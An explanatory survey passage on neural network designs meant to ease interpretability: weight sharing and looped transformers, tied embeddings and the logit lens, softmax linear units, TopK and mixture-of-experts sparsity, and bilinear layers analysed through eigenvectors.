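A transformer layer has an *attention* step, which copies information between the vectors of different tokens, followed by a *feed-forward* step, which contains the neurons and processes each vector separately. The layer adds its results to the vectors it received and passes the updated vectors to the next layer. An ordinary 12-layer model uses a different set of weights for each layer, while a model with *cross-layer sharing* uses the same set 12 times. Training computes a correction for each of the 12 uses of a weight and applies their sum to the one stored copy.

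Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) give the standard count of weights in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* If each vector has *d* numbers, attention uses four *d* × *d* matrices and the feed-forward step uses two matrices of 4*d*² weights each, which makes 12*d*² per layer. For *d* = 768 and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the totals are:

| | 12 separate layers | 1 layer used 12 times |
|---|---|---|
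| Layers | 84.9 million | 7.1 million |
| Table of token vectors | 23.0 million | 23.0 million |
| Total | 108 million | 30 million |

The layers shrink by a factor of 12, but the model still carries out 12 layers' worth of multiplications for every token.

### The Universal Transformer and ALBERT

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) introduced a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly. Ordinary transformers often failed at simple tasks that older recurrent networks handled easily, such as copying a string longer than any in the training data. The new model did better on these tasks and improved English-to-German translation by 0.9 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

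A year later, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much sharing hurts performance in *ALBERT*, their slimmed-down version of Google's language model BERT. They trained 12-layer versions whose layers shared all their weights, none of them, or only those in one of the two parts of a layer, and averaged the scores over five language benchmarks. They also tried a smaller token table, which stores 128 numbers per token and expands them to 768.

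| What the layers share | Weights, full table | Score | Weights, small table | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 108M | 82.3 | 89M | 81.6 |
| Attention only | 83M | 81.6 | 64M | 81.7 |
| Feed-forward only | 57M | 79.5 | 38M | 80.2 |
| Everything | 31M | 79.8 | 12M | 80.1 |

Full sharing lowered performance by 2.5 points with the large table and 1.5 with the small one, and nearly all of the drop came from sharing the feed-forward step rather than attention. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants sharing to make networks easier to understand, because the feed-forward step contains the neurons that an analyst would like to study only once.

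Lan and colleagues recovered the lost performance by widening the layers. Their largest model had 235 million weights and an average score of 88.7, compared with 87.2 for a 334-million-weight BERT trained for about as many hours. The two models also had different training tasks, so the higher score isn't due to sharing alone.

### One table for input and output

A much more common kind of sharing involves only the two ends of a language model. At the start, the model looks up each token's vector in a table called the *embedding matrix*. At the end, it uses a second table, the *unembedding matrix*, to score every token as a candidate for the next one. Each score is the *dot product* of the final state and that token's vector in the second table, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Models with *tied embeddings* use one table for both.

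This makes the input and output codes identical by construction, as *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) points out, so the analyst has one dictionary to learn instead of two. She can also use it to read the layers in between. The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the state after any layer and scores the vocabulary as if that layer were the last. Suppose the table lists "cat" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0.6, 0.8), and the state halfway through the model is (0.3, 0.9). The scores are 0.3 for "cat" and 0.18 + 0.72 = 0.9 for "dog", so "dog" is ahead at this point. According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), researchers have applied the same method to weights, which can show which words a component promotes.

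The logit lens also works without tied embeddings, since every language model has an unembedding matrix. Tying lets researchers use the same vectors on the input side, but it also makes the lens's output harder to interpret. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often returns the input token in more than half of the layers. OPT's tied embeddings probably contribute, because a state that has hardly changed since the start still points along its own token's vector.

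The shared table is also shaped more by its output job than by its input job. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares two training runs of OLMo-1B, one tied and one untied. With the best linear map fitted between the tables, the tied table had a similarity of 0.72 to the untied model's output table and 0.53 to its input table. Predictions decoded from the input layer, using a correction trained to make the decoding as good as possible, were about 9.2 bits from the model's final predictions in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The two runs used different versions of the training data, but a second pair of models showed the same bias towards the output. The bias shrank when the researchers strengthened the training signal from the input side, so an imbalance in training seems to be the cause.

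Tying the embeddings therefore removes a table but makes the first layers harder to decode. Designers of larger models are dropping tying anyway to improve performance. The Qwen3 models tie their embeddings at sizes up to 4 billion weights but not at 8 billion or more, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 among the large models with untied embeddings.

### Looped models in 2025 and 2026

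Interest in repeated layers has revived because they let a model compute for longer without having more weights. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this kind, Huginn, with 3.5 billion weights, and described it in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It works as follows:

1. Two ordinary layers turn the input tokens into a list of vectors, *e*.
2. The state *s* starts out as random numbers.
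3. A core of four layers combines *e* with the current state and produces a new one: *s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁). The model repeats this step as often as the user likes.
4. Two more ordinary layers and a tied embedding table turn the final state into scores for the next token.

The model feeds in *e* on every pass to keep the process stable. To see why, consider a one-number version, *R*(*e*, *s*) = *e* + 0.5*s*, with *e* = 3. Starting from 0, the state goes to 3, 4.5 and 5.25. Starting from 10, it goes to 8, 7 and 6.5. Both sequences approach 6, which researchers call a *fixed point* because another pass leaves it unchanged. The fixed point depends on the input but not on the starting value. Without *e*, the state would shrink to 0 whatever the input was.

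During training, the number of passes varied randomly around an average of 32. At 32 passes, Huginn performs a total of 132 layer computations with its eight layers.

The Ouro models from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeat their whole stack of 24 or 48 layers four times without feeding the input in again. They are also trained to predict the next token at the end of every pass, not just the last.

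With the number of weights held equal, looping helps a lot. Geiping and colleagues trained a twin of Huginn that used its core only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, the twin solved 1.8% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark and Huginn solved 9.0%. Zhu and colleagues compared Ouro with ordinary models from the Qwen3 family:

| Benchmark | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
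|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.4 | 62.5 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.9 | 70.3 | 72.9 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 82.4 | 25.8 | 59.6 |

These comparisons favor the looped models, because four passes through 1.4 billion weights take about as much computation per token as one pass through more than 5 billion. The Qwen3 models were also trained on different data. Still, the number of passes clearly matters. Ouro 1.4B scores 41 on MMLU after one pass, 60 after two and 67 after three or four. The score slowly falls beyond the four passes used in training, to 64 after eight.

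Schwethelm and colleagues made the comparison at equal computing cost. They trained 116 models in which every token went through 20 layers, some of them repeated one, two, four or eight times, and fitted a formula for the number of weights an ordinary model would need to do equally well on the same data:

effective weights = weights used once + *r*^0.46 × weights in the loop,

where *r* is the number of passes. If repeating a block were as good as adding new ones, the exponent would be 1, and if it were useless, the exponent would be 0. At four passes, the looped weights count about 1.9 times. A looped model with 410 million weights therefore matches an ordinary one with 580 million, but costs as much to train as one with a billion. Changes to the design can shift the exponent. Extra parallel connections between passes raised it to 0.65, which is still well short of 1.

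Those figures are for predicting text in general. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which looped models matched or beat ordinary ones on reasoning with the same amount of compute, but trailed them on factual knowledge. Zhu and colleagues found a similar split with artificial tasks. Small models stored about 2 bits of information per weight from made-up biographies, whether or not they looped. But on nested arithmetic with up to 24 operations, a three-layer model that looped four times got 92% right, while an ordinary 12-layer model using the same amount of compute got 35%. Looping seems to suit tasks that repeat the same procedure, but a model still needs weights to store facts.

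### Whether a repeated layer keeps the same job

The 2.6-billion-weight Ouro model has 48 different layers to explain, whereas an ordinary model of the same depth would have 192. Huginn, when run for 32 passes, has 8, whereas an ordinary model of that depth would have 132.

However, sharing weights across depth doesn't guarantee that a neuron means the same thing each time it is used. The copies of a convolutional curve detector across an image all mean the same thing because they receive the same kind of input, a patch of the previous layer. A repeated layer receives the output of the previous pass. If that output encodes information differently from the layer's earlier input, the same neuron could mean one thing on the first pass and something else on the third.

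In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in four models: Huginn, Ouro 1.4B, Parcae, and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted to looping. They ran each model on 256 GSM8K problems and measured how far the state after each layer was, on each pass, from its value on the 128th pass. Ouro's state kept drifting, but in the other three models the distance shrank quickly. The state after each layer settled on its own fixed point, so the model went through the same cycle of states on every later pass.

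Once the state stops changing, a layer has to behave the same way on every pass, since its weights and input are the same. Blayney and colleagues confirmed this by comparing attention patterns. A layer's pattern was most similar to its own pattern on other passes, and even Ouro behaved this way within the four passes it was trained with. Ordinary transformers tend to go through *stages of inference*, in which they spread information between tokens, build a general representation of the text and finally narrow down the next token. Blayney and colleagues found that Ouro goes through similar stages on every pass. At the start of a later pass, its early layers convert the state back from the next-token form the previous pass left it in. Huginn also repeats a cycle, but its attention doesn't resemble that of any ordinary model the researchers knew of.

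This is encouraging for the analyst, but the measurements are coarse. They cover how widely attention spreads and how well simple decoders work at each layer, and both could stay steady while a layer handles different content. A fixed point also makes only the later passes repetitive, and the most interesting computation may happen in the early passes, before the state settles.

A designer can at least make convergence more likely. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae that differed only in the fraction of the state that carries over directly from one pass to the next. The stages drifted when the fraction was 1, but stayed in place for 128 passes when it was 0.25, even though training had never used more than 16 passes. It's unclear whether stable models reason as well as less stable ones, and *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that researchers still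 disagree about whether looped models should learn fixed points.

### Reading the passes one by one

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) examined what the state contains. Their tool estimates how a small change in the state at one layer would alter the state at a later one, averaged over 1,000 passages of text. This lets them translate a state into words even if it encodes information differently from the final layer's state.

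When Ouro 2.6B processed the beginning of a sentence about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", its middle layers contained words such as "boots" and "footwear" on the first pass. From the second pass on, the same layers contained "Italy", which appears nowhere in the prompt. For an easier question, the answer "Paris" was present by the end of the first pass, while the answer to 47 + 38 didn't settle until the fourth. The same weights therefore handle different content on different passes, so analyzing the block once wouldn't show what happens on each pass.

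What the weights do to this content is much more regular. Wang and Reid fitted separate lenses to different passes of Huginn and compared them at matching points. The lenses for the 8th and 12th passes had a similarity of 0.9991, where 1 means identical up to scale. When they shifted the comparison by one pass, the similarity fell to 0.43. For Ouro, the average similarity was 0.885 at matching points and 0.555 for random pairs. A lens fitted to one pass therefore works for the others, almost exactly in Huginn and roughly in Ouro, so an analyst can cover the model's whole depth by fitting lenses for only one pass.

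The regularity disappears when the lens measures a layer's effect on the final output instead of on the end of its own pass. By that measure, two uses of the same Ouro layer were no more alike than any two layers (0.68 against 0.71). A layer's contribution to the answer depends on when it runs. An analyst could describe the block once but would still need to work out how the passes build on each other.

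Looping also complicates experiments. A standard way to test whether a concept matters is to delete it from the state and see if the answer changes. In Ouro, each pass tends to rebuild the deleted concept, so the experimenter has to delete it again on every remaining pass. Huginn receives the input again on every pass and relies on it. When Wang and Reid replaced this input partway through with that of a different prompt, the model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials, including those where they made the switch after 12 of the 16 passes. They conclude that the state retains information for only about two passes and that Huginn keeps recomputing the rest.

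The transferable lens is the closest thing to a measured saving that a search found, and it saves computer time for fitting a tool. The search found no study that measures whether people need less work to explain a looped model than an ordinary one of equal ability. Wang and Reid's study can't answer that question either, because their ordinary model, Qwen3.6-27B, has about ten times as many weights as Ouro 2.6B.

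### Fewer neurons for the same features

Sharing layers could also make superposition worse. The 12-layer model from the start of this section has 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward step, or 36,864 in total. With sharing, it has only 3,072 in total. If it needs as many features as before, each neuron has to help represent 12 times as many. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes earlier work in which features compete for a limited number of neurons, and sharing layers would increase that competition. A neuron might represent different features on different passes, but then the analyst would have to interpret it separately for each pass.

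There are reasons to doubt that superposition would be that bad in looped models. In Schwethelm and colleagues' experiments, the looped models that made the best use of a given computing budget were wider than the ordinary ones, so they had more neurons per layer. Zhu and colleagues' figure of 2 bits per weight also suggests that a model with fewer weights stores less information rather than packing it more tightly, although they measured memorised facts, not features. I found no study of superposition in looped models, so both the concern and these reasons to doubt it are guesses.

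### Reasoning that leaves no text

Today's language models often solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, which people can read and check. A looped model can do some of this work inside its passes, before it writes anything. Geiping and colleagues count this as an advantage because some reasoning may be hard to put into words. But it could also make the model's reasoning harder to follow, because the written steps are the easiest evidence to read.

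So far, Huginn doesn't seem to do much hidden reasoning of this kind. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for it by having the model answer arithmetic questions without writing any steps. If it worked out 2 × 3 + 1 step by step, for example, it should find 6 before 7. They tracked the intermediate result and the final answer through 16 passes on 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly. Both rose in prominence together in the early passes, with the final answer ahead. On GSM8K, Huginn without written steps scored 3.1% with 4 passes and 4.9% with 32, and going beyond 32 didn't help. With written steps it scored 24.9%.

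Lu and colleagues also found that what a layer appears to contain depends heavily on the tool used to decode it. After the last layer of the core, the logit lens gave words like "friendships" and "impulse", while decoding the same state through Huginn's own final layers gave digits. After the core's first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the final layers gave general words such as "answer". An analyst with only one of these tools could easily conclude that a layer contains nothing relevant.

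Zhu and colleagues argue that looping can make reasoning more transparent. A model's written steps sometimes justify an answer it has already reached, whereas the passes are the computation that produces the answer. Each pass can also be turned into text, because Ouro learns to predict the next token after every pass. When Ouro judged whether 1,000 pairs of questions meant the same thing, its answers after the second and fourth passes matched in only 36% of cases, which Zhu and colleagues take as evidence that the later passes contribute to the answer. But random yes-or-no answers would match about half the time, so a rate as low as 36% suggests that its answers after the second pass may have been mostly yes or mostly no. The test also doesn't show why an answer changed between passes.

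Wang and Reid's results are better evidence that steps a model doesn't write out can be read. They asked two models, Ouro and Huginn, which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. In Ouro, signs of "euro" faded after the second pass while those of "Italy" grew, and the model correctly answered "lira". In Huginn, "Italy" hardly appeared on any pass, and the model answered "euro". The lens showed which step was missing, though the researchers knew in advance which word to look for.

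## The case for changing the activation function

Weight sharing restricts which weights a network can learn. A designer can instead leave the weights free and change the activation function. Elhage and colleagues argued for this in 2022, reasoning that many designs may perform about equally well but differ greatly in how hard they are to reverse engineer. Researchers who want to understand networks can often choose how to build them, so they should look for the designs that are easiest to reverse engineer.

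The condition about performance matters because readability alone is easy to achieve. A linear regression is simple to understand, but it usually makes much worse predictions than a neural network. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the largest language models already cost millions of dollars to train. They doubted that companies would pay millions more for an equally capable model just because it was easier to interpret.

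Two designs based on this argument treat individual neurons in opposite ways. *Softmax linear units* encourage each neuron to have one meaning, so that an analyst can read the network neuron by neuron. *Bilinear layers* make individual neurons less important, and their arithmetic is simple enough that an analyst can calculate from the weights which inputs drive an output.

### Softmax linear units

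In 2022 many transformers used an activation function called GeLU, which is very close to *x* × sigmoid(1.7*x*). The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1 and works like a dimmer switch. A neuron with a large positive sum keeps nearly all of it, and one with a large negative sum keeps almost nothing. Each neuron's switch depends only on its own sum. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes it depend on the whole layer:

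SoLU(*x*)ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × exp(*x*ᵢ) / (exp(*x*₁) + exp(*x*₂) + … + exp(*x*ₙ))

The fraction, which is the softmax, gives each neuron a share of a fixed total of 1, and the exponential hands most of that total to the largest sums. In a layer with four neurons it works like this:

| Input | Share for each neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |
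| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

In the first row, the two large values nearly eliminate the small ones. The other two rows show why SoLU should discourage superposition. A feature on one neuron keeps 95% of its strength, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons keeps only 25%. Part of this difference comes from the size of the numbers, but even (2, 0, 0, 0), a vector of the same length as (1, 1, 1, 1), keeps 71%. Because spread-out features reach the next layer weakened, training should favor putting each important feature on its own neuron.

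SoLU made neurons look much more readable in early experiments, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. Elhage and colleagues point out that one would expect this loss if superposition is useful to a network. They then found that adding a *LayerNorm* after the SoLU recovered the lost performance. LayerNorm is a standard operation that subtracts the average of a layer's activations and divides the result by their standard deviation.

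With the LayerNorm, a SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size at every scale from 10 million to 50 billion weights (1.01 times at 50 billion). SoLU models did somewhat better on arithmetic and somewhat worse on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, with no clear trend on the other tests. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%. The researchers hadn't tuned any settings for SoLU, so it may be able to perform better than these results suggest.

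### Sixty neurons from each model

To test whether SoLU models were easier for people to read, three of the researchers judged 60 randomly chosen neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages of text that activated it strongly, with the activations highlighted. They had one to two minutes to find a single rule, such as "the word apple" or "any phrase relating to music", that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

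In the four smaller sizes, from 1 to 40 layers, they found such a rule for about 35% of the ordinary neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion weights, the figures were 33% and 42%. That difference is about five neurons out of 60, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap of about 15 neurons at all four smaller sizes is much harder to explain by chance.

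Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank. The largest model seemed to represent more sophisticated concepts, which people might need more than two minutes to recognise. SoLU may also be less effective in very deep networks. The smaller benefit is a problem for the whole approach because the models people most want to understand today are probably even larger.

The extra LayerNorm also accounts for some of the improvement. A 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model. The three judges also disagreed about the ordinary neurons. One accepted only about 20% of them, while the other two accepted about 40%. All three accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons. In discussions afterwards, the stricter judge seemed to have been less willing to overlook weak activations that didn't fit the rule.

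The researchers then explored the SoLU models more freely and found many kinds of neuron they had not been able to find in ordinary models. One neuron in a one-layer model fires on base64, which encodes data as strings of letters and digits. Because a neuron in a one-layer model can affect the output only directly, an analyst can multiply its outgoing weights by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it makes more likely. This neuron made random-looking strings of upper- and lower-case letters more likely and ordinary English words less likely, which supports the interpretation suggested by the text examples.

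Neurons in larger models had different functions at different depths. Early neurons often combined tokens into words. One, for example, fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending". Some late neurons turned words back into tokens. One fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely, which helps the model write "stragglers" one token at a time. A neuron in the middle layers fires on numbers only when they count people. The gain in interpretability was largest in the early layers, where the researchers had made almost no progress with ordinary models despite considerable effort.

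Even if every neuron in a model had a clear meaning, most of the work of reverse engineering the model would remain. Elhage and colleagues note that GPT-3 has millions of neurons, and that no one could understand how the model works as a whole from a list of a million meanings.

### How LayerNorm may let superposition back in

The LayerNorm that rescued performance may also have undone part of what SoLU was supposed to achieve. Take two inputs of equal length, one with a feature on a single neuron and one with a feature spread over two:

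| | On one neuron | Spread over two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (2.83, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 0, 0) |
| Length | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| After SoLU | (2.40, 0, 0, 0) | (0.88, 0.88, 0, 0) |
| Length | 2.40 | 1.25 |
| After LayerNorm | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Length | 2 | 2 |

SoLU leaves the spread-out feature about half as strong as the other one. LayerNorm then brings both back to full strength before the next layer receives them. But Elhage and colleagues interpreted the activations before the LayerNorm, where a spread-out feature is small and easy to overlook.

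The algebra leads to the same conclusion. LayerNorm ignores the overall size of its input, so dividing every activation by the same number beforehand makes no difference. The bottom of the softmax fraction is such a number, and it cancels:

LayerNorm(SoLU(*x*)) = LayerNorm(*x* × exp(*x*))

The fixed total that the neurons share therefore changes only the activations that the analyst sees, not the model's output. The exponential still affects the output, because it exaggerates differences within a layer. If the input is (4, 1, 1, 0), the first activation starts out 4 times as large as each of the next two and ends up 80 times as large.

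This suggests that features on single neurons dominate whenever one of them is active, and that features spread across neurons matter mainly when none is. To test this, one of the researchers took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially before parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand text examples by whether they fitted this description, some chosen by the neuron's activation before the LayerNorm and some by its activation afterwards. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm. The test was informal and he knew which set each example came from, but Elhage and colleagues believe the difference is real because it was so large.

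SoLU may therefore make some features easier to read while making others harder to find than in an ordinary model. An analyst who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly conclude that she understood the whole layer. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, since they understood many more features than before. They also saw moderate evidence that superposition is real, because performance fell when SoLU discouraged it and recovered when LayerNorm allowed it again. But LayerNorm can also improve performance by making training more stable, which was the original reason for adding it.

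Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the blinded test as well. The judges saw only the text that activated each neuron most strongly, and a neuron can have one meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when it fires strongly would usually have only that meaning when it fires weakly. Further experiments made them doubt this, especially for designs that push strong activations to have one meaning, as SoLU does. The increase from 35% to 60% is good evidence that more neurons have a clear *main* meaning, but it provides little evidence about whether those neurons have other meanings.

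### Setting most activations to zero

SoLU models are uncommon, according to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). The survey describes a 2023 project that drew a graph for each neuron in such models, showing the sequences of tokens that activate it. The graphs explained many more neurons than before but failed on the more complex ones in later layers.

More recent designs set weak activations to exactly zero instead of only shrinking them. The TopK function keeps the *k* largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so with *k* = 2, (4, 1, 3, 2) becomes (4, 0, 3, 0). *TopK Language Models* (2025) applies this function at chosen layers of a transformer. This gives the model's own activations the sparse form that researchers would otherwise extract from a trained model with a sparse autoencoder, the main rival approach. The paper reports that the models keep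 their abilities, and that researchers can steer their output by changing individual neurons and follow how a neuron develops during training.

TopK closes the loophole that LayerNorm opened, because rescaling can't restore an activation that has been set to zero. But TopK leaves several neurons active in each layer, and a network could still spread a feature across them.

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) builds on the observation that language models are easier to interpret when their layers are very wide and only a few neurons are active at a time. Very wide layers take a lot of compute to train, so the paper's model, MoE-X, divides each layer into blocks called experts and runs only a few of them for each token. It also keeps activations sparse within each expert and gives priority to the experts with the fewest active neurons when routing tokens. MoE-X performs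 about as well as dense models on chess and ordinary text, and its neurons score higher on interpretability than features from sparse autoencoders. It predicts text better than GPT-2, but GPT-2 is a 2019 model family whose largest model has 1.5 billion weights, so researchers have not yet shown that the idea works at the scale where SoLU's benefits faded.

It is also unclear whether giving each neuron a single meaning makes models perform worse. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another survey, cites one study in which models improved when their neurons had more mixed meanings and a second in which more capable models had neurons with clearer meanings.

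### Bilinear layers

The other design avoids the question of what single neurons mean. In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey (2023) explains why an ordinary ReLU layer is hard to analyze. ReLU multiplies each neuron's weighted sum by 1 if the sum is positive and by 0 if it isn't, so for any one input the layer is a set of weighted sums with some switched off. An analyst who could tell from the weights which features switch off which neurons would understand the layer. But the only general way to find out is to run the input through the layer and see which sums are positive, which is the calculation she is trying to explain.

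A bilinear layer replaces the switches with a second set of weighted sums. It multiplies the input *x* by two matrices, *W* and *V*, and then multiplies the results entry by entry:

*g*(*x*) = (*Wx*) ⊙ (*Vx*)

For example, if *Wx* = (2, 3) and *Vx* = (5, −1), then *g*(*x*) = (10, −3). A third matrix, *P*, turns these numbers into the layer's output. The layer has no other activation function, because multiplying two sums that both depend on the input is already nonlinear.

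Today's language models typically use *gated* layers, which compute (*Wx*) ⊙ σ(*Vx*), where σ is an activation function. The most common version, SwiGLU, uses Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU. Removing σ gives a bilinear layer, so switching to bilinear layers is a small change for most models.

Every output of a bilinear layer is a sum of products of pairs of inputs, with a fixed coefficient for each product. Sharkey hopes this will help researchers understand networks even if they have exponentially many features, as some researchers fear. Nobody could study that many features one at a time. But people can understand a computer program without looking at every possible run, because they can read its code. An analyst might similarly learn the rules by which a layer builds complicated features from pairs of simpler ones. Sharkey describes this part of the argument as speculative.

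### From weights to eigenvectors

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a method that uses only the weights. It has four steps:

1. Take one neuron, with weights *w* from the first matrix and *v* from the second. Its activation is (*w*·*x*)(*v*·*x*), which is the sum of *w*ᵢ*v*ⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ over all pairs of inputs. Write the coefficients *w*ᵢ*v*ⱼ in a square matrix.
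2. Choose an output to explain, such as the score for the digit 5. Add up the matrices of all the neurons, each multiplied by its neuron's effect on that output. The result is a single matrix *Q*, and the output equals *x*ᵀ*Qx*.
3. Make *Q* symmetric. The product *x*₁*x*₂ is the same as *x*₂*x*₁, so only the sum of their two coefficients matters, and the analyst can replace both with their average.
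4. Split *Q* into *eigenvectors*. Any symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions *e*₁, *e*₂, … of length 1, each with a number λ called its eigenvalue, such that

*x*ᵀ*Qx* = λ₁(*e*₁·*x*)² + λ₂(*e*₂·*x*)² + …

Each term measures how far the input points along one direction, squares the result and multiplies it by a fixed number, the eigenvalue. The directions don't interact, so the analyst can study them one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalues. The formula is exact for every input, whereas a ReLU layer has no such formula.

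The smallest interesting case is a neuron that multiplies two inputs, with *w* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0, 1). Its activation is *x*₁*x*₂. The matrix from step 1 has a single 1 in the top right corner, and averaging in step 3 gives

| | *x*₁ | *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| ***x*₁** | 0 | ½ |
| ***x*₂** | ½ | 0 |

One eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2, with an eigenvalue of ½, and the other is (1, −1)/√2, with an eigenvalue of −½. Putting them into the formula gives

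*x*₁*x*₂ = ((*x*₁ + *x*₂)² − (*x*₁ − *x*₂)²) / 4

For *x* = (3, 2), this is (25 − 1)/4 = 6, the product of 3 and 2. If the inputs are features that are either present (1) or absent (0), the neuron detects whether both are present. If only one is present, both squares are 1 and cancel out. If both are present, the first square is 4 and the second is 0, so the output is 1. A large positive and a large negative eigenvalue of similar size are therefore typical of a layer that detects whether two features are both present.

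### Digits and clothes

Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on networks with a single bilinear layer, trained on small pictures of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or clothes. Each eigenvector corresponds to a pattern of pixels, so it can be viewed as an image. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top in two different positions, and the next two detect the lower part. The negative eigenvectors, which count against a 5, are less intuitive, but one responds to an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 has a horizontal line. The eigenvectors for clothes mostly detect edges in particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs.

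Very few of these eigenvectors matter. In an earlier version of this work, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), a network with 300 eigenvectors per digit lost less than 1% of its accuracy when the researchers kept only ten. The most important eigenvectors were also very similar across training runs, so they are less likely to be accidents of training.

The eigenvectors can also expose faults. In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors relied on isolated pixels near the edge of the picture, where digits almost never have ink. Pearce and colleagues used this to design faint patterns from the weights, without running the network, that make it misread digits. Training with noisy pictures removed most of these stray pixels and made the eigenvectors look more like digits.

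Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a task whose rule was already known. In 2023 Stephen Casper had challenged researchers to discover the rule by which a small network labelled pictures of digits "true" or "false". The rule was based on whether a picture resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. The people who solved the challenge needed the training data, a hint and some ingenuity. When Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task, its single large eigenvector showed the 1. An eigenvector suits this rule unusually well, because squaring makes a match and an exact opposite count equally. The method also can't analyze Casper's original network, which isn't bilinear.

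Squaring can make individual eigenvectors misleading. One eigenvector for the digit 1 contains a 1 that slants one way in its positive part and a 1 that slants the other way in its negative part, so it has two meanings. The most important positive eigenvector for the digit 1 responds most strongly to pictures of 4s, and the network seems to get the right answer only because a negative eigenvector cancels this response. An analyst who looked only at the positive eigenvector would draw the wrong conclusion. The researchers expect more eigenvectors with mixed meanings in language models, where each input contains only a few of the many possible features.

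### Small language models

In a digit classifier, the analyst knows which outputs to explain. A layer in the middle of a language model has no such outputs, so Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features before and after the layer. They then used the weights to calculate how the earlier features produce the later ones.

Their main example comes from a six-layer model with 33 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. One output feature is active on words such as "not" and "never", and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. Its strongest interactions are between features for negation and features that predict negative words such as "bad". Neither kind of feature has much effect alone. If the text so far points to a negative word and the current word is "not", the layer shifts the prediction towards a positive one. Two of the matrix's eigenvalues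 stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, as in the *x*₁*x*₂ example. Using only the eigenvectors for these two eigenvalues, the researchers could predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when the activation was strong.

They say they picked this circuit because it was clear. To see how typical it is, they tested many features from this model and from two others with 162 and 335 million weights. A single eigenvector predicted a feature's activation with an average correlation of about 0.65, and for most features two eigenvectors reached more than 0.75. This is encouraging, but a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only a little over half of the variation (0.75² = 0.56). The figures also leave out inputs on which the feature was inactive, where the predictions were generally worse.

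The results also depend heavily on the sparse autoencoder. When Pearce and colleagues trained one for 16 times as long, the average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder reproduced the model's activations only slightly better. So for now, bilinear layers in deep models supplement sparse autoencoders rather than replace them. They make it possible to work out exactly how the features an autoencoder finds combine within a layer.

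### What bilinear layers cost

Sharkey's evidence on performance came from a 2020 comparison by Noam Shazeer, in which bilinear layers did at least as well as ReLU and GeLU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU. Those models had only about 120 million weights. Pearce and colleagues made their own comparison with models of about 30 million weights, including a gated layer that uses ReLU. The numbers are the prediction error (loss) after training, so lower is better:

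| | Bilinear | Gated ReLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's loss with 6% less data. But a bilinear layer runs a little faster because it skips the activation function, and this made up for nearly all of the difference when both models trained for the same amount of time. Pearce and colleagues note that a more efficient implementation of SwiGLU could bring the gap back.

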